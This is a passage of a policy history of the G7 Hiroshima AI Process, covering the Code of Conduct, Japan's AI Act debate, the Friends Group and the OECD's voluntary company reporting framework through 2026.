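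Some developers also endorsed the Code quickly. By 1 December, the ministers had welcomed the organisations that had already made statements of support, though they did not name or count them. The American start-up Inflection listed all eleven actions in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* and wrote that it supported them "alongside G7 governments and a group of leading AI companies". Inflection had signed the White House commitments in July, and wrote that the Code built on them and extended them beyond the United States. A company that had signed those commitments could endorse the Code with few new promises, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the Code changed how anyone worked.

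Press coverage was favourable but cautious about the agreement's force. A Reuters report, published in the South China Morning Post as *G7 countries agree to artificial intelligence code of conduct for companies*, called the Code a landmark in how major countries govern AI, but contrasted the EU's lead on regulation with the "more hands-off approach" of Japan and the United States. TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* described the Code as a practical, non-binding framework for businesses. In December the Yomiuri went further, arguing that because the guidelines had no legal force, each G7 country urgently needed its own regulations, as well as better technology for checking whether online information is authentic. It was especially concerned about false information ahead of the 2024 elections in Taiwan, the United States and the European Union.

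### Overlap with national rules

Habuka and Socol de la Osa made the most detailed case for the Code, although they also criticised it. They compared its eleven actions with one document from each of five jurisdictions: the EU's AI Act (which covers France, Germany and Italy), Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, and the American companies' commitments to the White House.

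The comparison showed a great deal of overlap. The European and Japanese documents have provisions related to all eleven actions in the Code. Canada's code has none on research priorities or on global challenges such as climate change, the British document has none on global challenges, and the American commitments have none on data quality, personal data or intellectual property. Some governments go further than the Code. The AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI and requires developers to summarise the content they trained their models on.

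The overlap is real, but it exists partly because some of the documents draw on others. Japan put the Hiroshima principles into its business guidelines in April 2024, and the Code itself builds on the American commitments. The comparison also matches documents by subject, so a European legal duty and an American company's promise count equally, even though a regulator can enforce only the duty. The comparison shows that governments broadly agree on what developers should attend to, but not that they would demand the same standard.

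Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the difference in legal force as a reason to have the Code. The EU has binding rules, and Canada was drafting some when they wrote, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter or sector-by-sector regulation. A company that works in all of them faces several sets of demands. If each government based its rules on the same eleven actions, the Code could connect the binding systems with the voluntary ones and reduce duplicate work. The AI Act offers one way to do this, because it provides for codes of practice that can draw on international standards. A voluntary code can also gain some force indirectly, when companies write it into contracts or a court considers it when deciding whether a developer was negligent.

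Their main criticism, that the Code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", also affects this argument. Governments with very different laws could all accept the text because it was general. But because it is general, a company that follows it cannot be confident of having met any one regulator's requirements, which reduces the saving that a common code should bring.

They therefore propose a more detailed second version. It would begin with a shared glossary and a way to identify advanced systems, perhaps by the amount of computation, the size and quality of the training data, or the kinds of input and output they handle. It would sort systems by their potential for harm, as the AI Act does, and refer to existing risk-management standards. Companies would use standard formats for transparency and incident reports, so that readers could compare them. These changes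 would fit a voluntary code and remove much of the vagueness.

Other proposals would be harder to agree on. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to consider certification and repeated audits for high-risk systems, limits on governments' own use of AI, and duties for deployers and users. They also suggest cheap and fast ways for people to seek redress when AI harms them, and a discussion of whether to shift the burden of proof, so that victims would no longer have to show how a system caused the damage. Only the legislatures and courts of the G7 countries could make that last change to their laws.

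## Matsumoto's second term and the process from 2024 to 2026

Matsumoto returned to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) on 14 December 2023, eight days after the G7 leaders endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework. The main texts were complete, and Italy was about to take over the G7 chair. Japan still had to persuade more governments and companies to support the texts, and to decide whether its own AI rules should stay voluntary.

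In *2024 MIC Minister's New Year's Greeting*, Matsumoto (2024) called the framework the first international policy framework on generative AI. He expected that spreading its results would help countries cooperate on reliable AI and keep the internet free and open. His greeting a year earlier had barely mentioned AI.

Speaking to the AI Strategy Council on 22 May 2024, he argued that AI rules have to be interoperable and countries have to coordinate because digital services cross borders. He also credited Japan with leading a revision of the OECD's AI principles that month, which drew on the Hiroshima texts. He was cautious about domestic rules and wanted the government to consider both how to widen the opportunities and how to limit the risks. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he said his ministry was preparing measures against false information made with generative AI, possibly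 including new rules, and would weigh them against freedom of expression.

He gave more detail in a written statement for the council's meeting on 2 August, which appears in the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The Diet had just passed a law requiring large online platforms to handle removals faster and more transparently. Matsumoto expected the law to help against AI-generated falsehoods and intended, where necessary, to ask platforms to follow it before it took effect. He would also consider technical and legal ways of dealing with AI-generated content once an expert panel had made its recommendations.

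Matsumoto therefore supported binding law for the platforms that spread false information. He did not take a position in either statement on binding rules for AI developers. He pointed to guidelines for them and promised that the ministry would consider further steps in light of the experts' discussion.

Other members of the government addressed legislation more directly. Sanae Takaichi, the science and technology minister, told the August meeting that Japan needed to examine whether it should have an AI law, and noted surveys in which most people wanted some regulation. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida set out four principles: Japan should address risks while promoting innovation, with guidelines as the base; its system should be flexible enough for a fast-changing technology; the system should follow international guidelines; and the government should buy and use AI properly itself.

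Matsumoto left the ministry in October 2024, when Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida as prime minister. The "Minister Matsumoto" in the Digital Agency's press conferences of 2025 and 2026 is Hisashi Matsumoto, a different politician.

### Guidelines or law

Kishida had in mind the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and the economy ministry, METI, published on 19 April 2024. They cover companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their work, and they carry no penalties. The ministries updated them in April 2025.

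The experts who met in August 2024 disagreed about whether this was enough. Several feared that a strict law would harm Japanese industry. One argued that companies would lose their reason to develop AI in Japan if it regulated more heavily than the United States. Another pointed out that people can produce disinformation and commit fraud without AI, so an AI law might be the wrong tool. A third doubted that official certification could work, because the technology changes so quickly that certificates would soon be out of date.

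On the other side, a consumer representative described investment scams that used AI in social media advertisements and asked for legal limits and remedies for victims. Another expert worried about employers using AI to assess job applicants and doubted that they were following even existing laws and guidelines. A member of the AI Strategy Council wanted at least a small, flexible legal basis so that the government could act in an emergency and monitor foreign companies.

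Even an expert who wanted to hold back on legislation said that foreign companies turned to another subject when told the guidelines carried no penalties. The expert added that major companies did comply, but that Japan should consider compelling developers to disclose information and should make sure that conscientious companies did not lose out. Another proposal was for a mixed system in which developers of AI models would report regularly on how they manage risk, and also after serious incidents, while existing laws and the guidelines would cover everyone else.

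The AI Act, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025, is closer to the guidelines than to that proposal. Formally an act to promote the research, development and use of AI, it created a strategy headquarters in the cabinet and required a national plan. *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは？* (Ema 2025), a set of slides for a University of Tokyo event, summarises the two articles that matter most for companies. Under Article 13, the government must draw up guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it gathers information and analyses cases in which the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and it can then give companies guidance and advice.

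Companies need to cooperate with these inquiries, but the Act has no penalties. It also does not require a developer to test a model, obtain a licence or publish a safety report before release.

A council member defended this design on 2 June 2025, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The member argued that authorities with strong penalties often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, so officials and companies might raise problems earlier if no one faced punishment. This is plausible for companies that want a good relationship with the Japanese government, but less convincing for the foreign companies that had lost interest when they heard the guidelines had no penalties.

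Ishiba told the same meeting that the state would investigate when AI violated people's rights, and would advise or guide the companies involved where necessary. Japan's Cabinet Office published the national plan that December. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and includes a section on taking the lead in AI governance.

### The Friends Group

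Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024 at an OECD ministerial meeting, with 49 countries and regions as members. Matsumoto told the council later that month that he had felt considerable support there and wanted more countries to join.

Joining the group commits a government to very little. Teramura and Iida write that members should support "the spirit" of the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, and they describe the group's work as meeting and sharing information. They mention no duty to pass a law or to make companies follow the Code.

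The group had 53 members by August 2024, 56 by May 2025 and 66 by March 2026. By 2025 it included the whole G7, India, Singapore, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Brazil. The growth shows that many governments were willing to be associated with the process, but it is weak evidence that any of them changed its policy, because membership requires so little.

A parallel Partners' Community began in February 2025 for companies and other organisations that support the process. It had 38 members a year later, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

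The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Of the 66 members, 34 took part and nine sent ministers, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). Japan was the only G7 country among those nine, which also included Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. Brazil came as an observer. In a message to the meeting, Takaichi, by then prime minister, recalled that as communications minister she had proposed international talks on AI development principles at the G7 meeting of 2016.

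The meeting produced an action plan for the following year, made up of projects that members and partners volunteered to run. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided them between governance and the wider use of AI. Some would be new and concrete:

- Singapore and Japan would compare the Code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.
- Thailand would host a workshop with the OECD on a toolkit for AI policy.
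- SaferAI, a European non-profit, would hold a workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.
- The World Bank and MIC would run courses in Japan for member countries.

Other entries describe work that companies were already doing. The design software company Autodesk listed its existing principles and the AI information cards it had published for its products. Anthropic listed its website on model safety and its research on how people use AI. The only ministries and regulators leading projects were from Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. The plan is more useful as a programme of training and exchange than as a way of applying the Code, and it has no procedure for checking whether the projects succeeded.

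### How companies report on the Code

In 2023 the G7 left open the question of how to monitor the Code of Conduct. The ministers took up the question at Trento in March 2024, under the Italian presidency, and the OECD then designed a questionnaire at the G7's request, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it that summer. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

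The original questionnaire was for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It has seven parts, with a mixture of yes-or-no and open questions, which Teramura and Iida summarise:

- **Identifying risks:** how the organisation defines and classifies the risks of AI
- **Managing risks and security:** what it does about risks and vulnerabilities throughout a system's life
- **Transparency:** how it shares the results of its risk evaluations
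- **Governance and incidents:** how it explains its risk policies to users and the public
- **AI-generated content:** whether it uses labels, watermarks or other ways of tracing content
- **Research:** how it works with others on safety and invests in it
- **Human and global interests:** how it supports digital literacy, for example

No outsider verifies the answers. Each organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and the OECD publishes them in full. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* adds that the OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations it lists. The framework has no way of detecting a false answer, though a journalist or former employee could expose one and embarrass the company.

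Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what protection they need. In the Friends Group's action plan, the company states that it uses the OECD framework to report on how it applies this policy. Readers can learn from its reports what rules it has set itself and how it claims to follow them. But the Code has no required tests or risk thresholds, so readers cannot compare the company's results with a common standard.

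### The first reports

The OECD published the first reports on 22 April 2025. Teramura and Iida, and separately Ema, count 19. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a timeline by an American campaign group, gives 17, but it omits three organisations that were on the ministry's list by July. That list has 20 names, and the OECD analysed 20 reports in September. Most likely, 19 organisations reported in April and one more joined by July.

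Seven of the 20 were Japanese, including NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The rest came from Germany, Canada, Israel, Romania and South Korea, and included Fayston Preparatory School. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom.

Several important developers were missing from the July list. It did not include Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI, France's Mistral AI or any Chinese developer. Amazon was also absent, although it had committed to taking part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025).

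In its analysis that September, the OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI tools to understand how models behave. Large technology companies were generally further ahead. The analysis relied on the organisations' own reports, so it is better evidence of which methods they use than of how well the methods work.

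The reports also varied widely. Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025) attributed this partly to the questionnaire's loose structure. It also noted that organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists what appear to be page counts of 10 for Anthropic, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. A longer report is not necessarily better, but differences this large make the reports harder to compare, and allowing comparison was one of the framework's main purposes.

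Ema interviewed 11 of the companies and found that they were unsure what the questions meant. Some could not tell whether to describe a particular AI system or the policy of the whole company, or whether to answer as a developer, a provider or both. They also had different readers in mind, including governments, business customers, shareholders, job applicants and their own staff. Companies that sell to other businesses found it particularly delicate to disclose information about work for clients.

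The companies wanted clearer templates and examples, but they also valued the freedom to decide what to disclose. They worried that someone would use the reports to score or rank them, and wanted the framework to remain voluntary and free of evaluation. But readers who want to know which developers are careful need some way to evaluate them. Ema also found that writing the report could prompt a company to organise its own AI governance, a benefit that does not depend on outside readers. Because she interviewed only companies that had reported, her findings cannot explain why others did not.

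The American think tank Brookings similarly concluded that the audience for the reports was uncertain. It recommended raising awareness of the framework and verifying companies' reports more rigorously, but considered the process an unusually attractive place to build agreement on reducing risk. CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports, but in June 2025 it urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, with a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

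In June 2025, Hideto Kawasaki, MIC's parliamentary vice-minister, proposed a more modest use for the reports. He suggested that officials should draw on them when gathering information under the AI Act. This would save companies from answering similar questions twice and give the voluntary reports some role in a legal process.

### A second version

The first version of the framework attracted 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which addressed several of the complaints. The new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, so organisations no longer have to guess which role to answer in. It is also simpler for small companies and covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

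The OECD (2026) announced that, by the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. They included Amazon, Mistral AI, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with many smaller French companies and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Meta and xAI were still absent. Anthropic was also absent, though it may not have stopped reporting. The new version should produce answers that are easier to compare, and it reaches many more companies that use AI. It remains voluntary, and organisations that pledge may not go on to report, as Amazon's absence in 2025 had shown.

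The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion in its next review. It has since begun a series of articles on the submissions. *Inside AI risk management* was the first, followed by *Governing agentic AI*, which covers how organisations control AI agents.

### The G7 in 2026

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD's launch. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they commended the revised framework, welcomed the Friends Group's action plan and recognised international efforts to broaden participation. They also planned talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare, an aim dating back to Takasaki.

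The Japanese summary is slightly more generous to Japan than the declaration. In the declaration, the ministers recognised the reporting framework as "a key multi-stakeholder platform". *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, extends that recognition to the Hiroshima AI Process as a whole.

The process was less prominent at the leaders' summit in Evian, France, in June. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers, central banks and cybersecurity experts to look at the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, but Takaichi raised it at a working lunch on AI on 17 June, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

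By then the other governments had a more immediate concern, their dependence on American AI. On 12 June the United States had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, describes how the suspension made this dependence a central issue at the summit, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The Code of Conduct does not address which countries may use AI, because its drafters were concerned with how companies develop it.

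Bitter also writes that the leaders agreed to share data and to work towards "common standards" for assessing AI models. In April 2023, the drafters at Takasaki had dropped a similar phrase after European objections.

Japan continued to present the process as the basis of its AI diplomacy. In mid-2026 a parliamentary vice-minister cited it at an international meeting and announced that Japan would host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.
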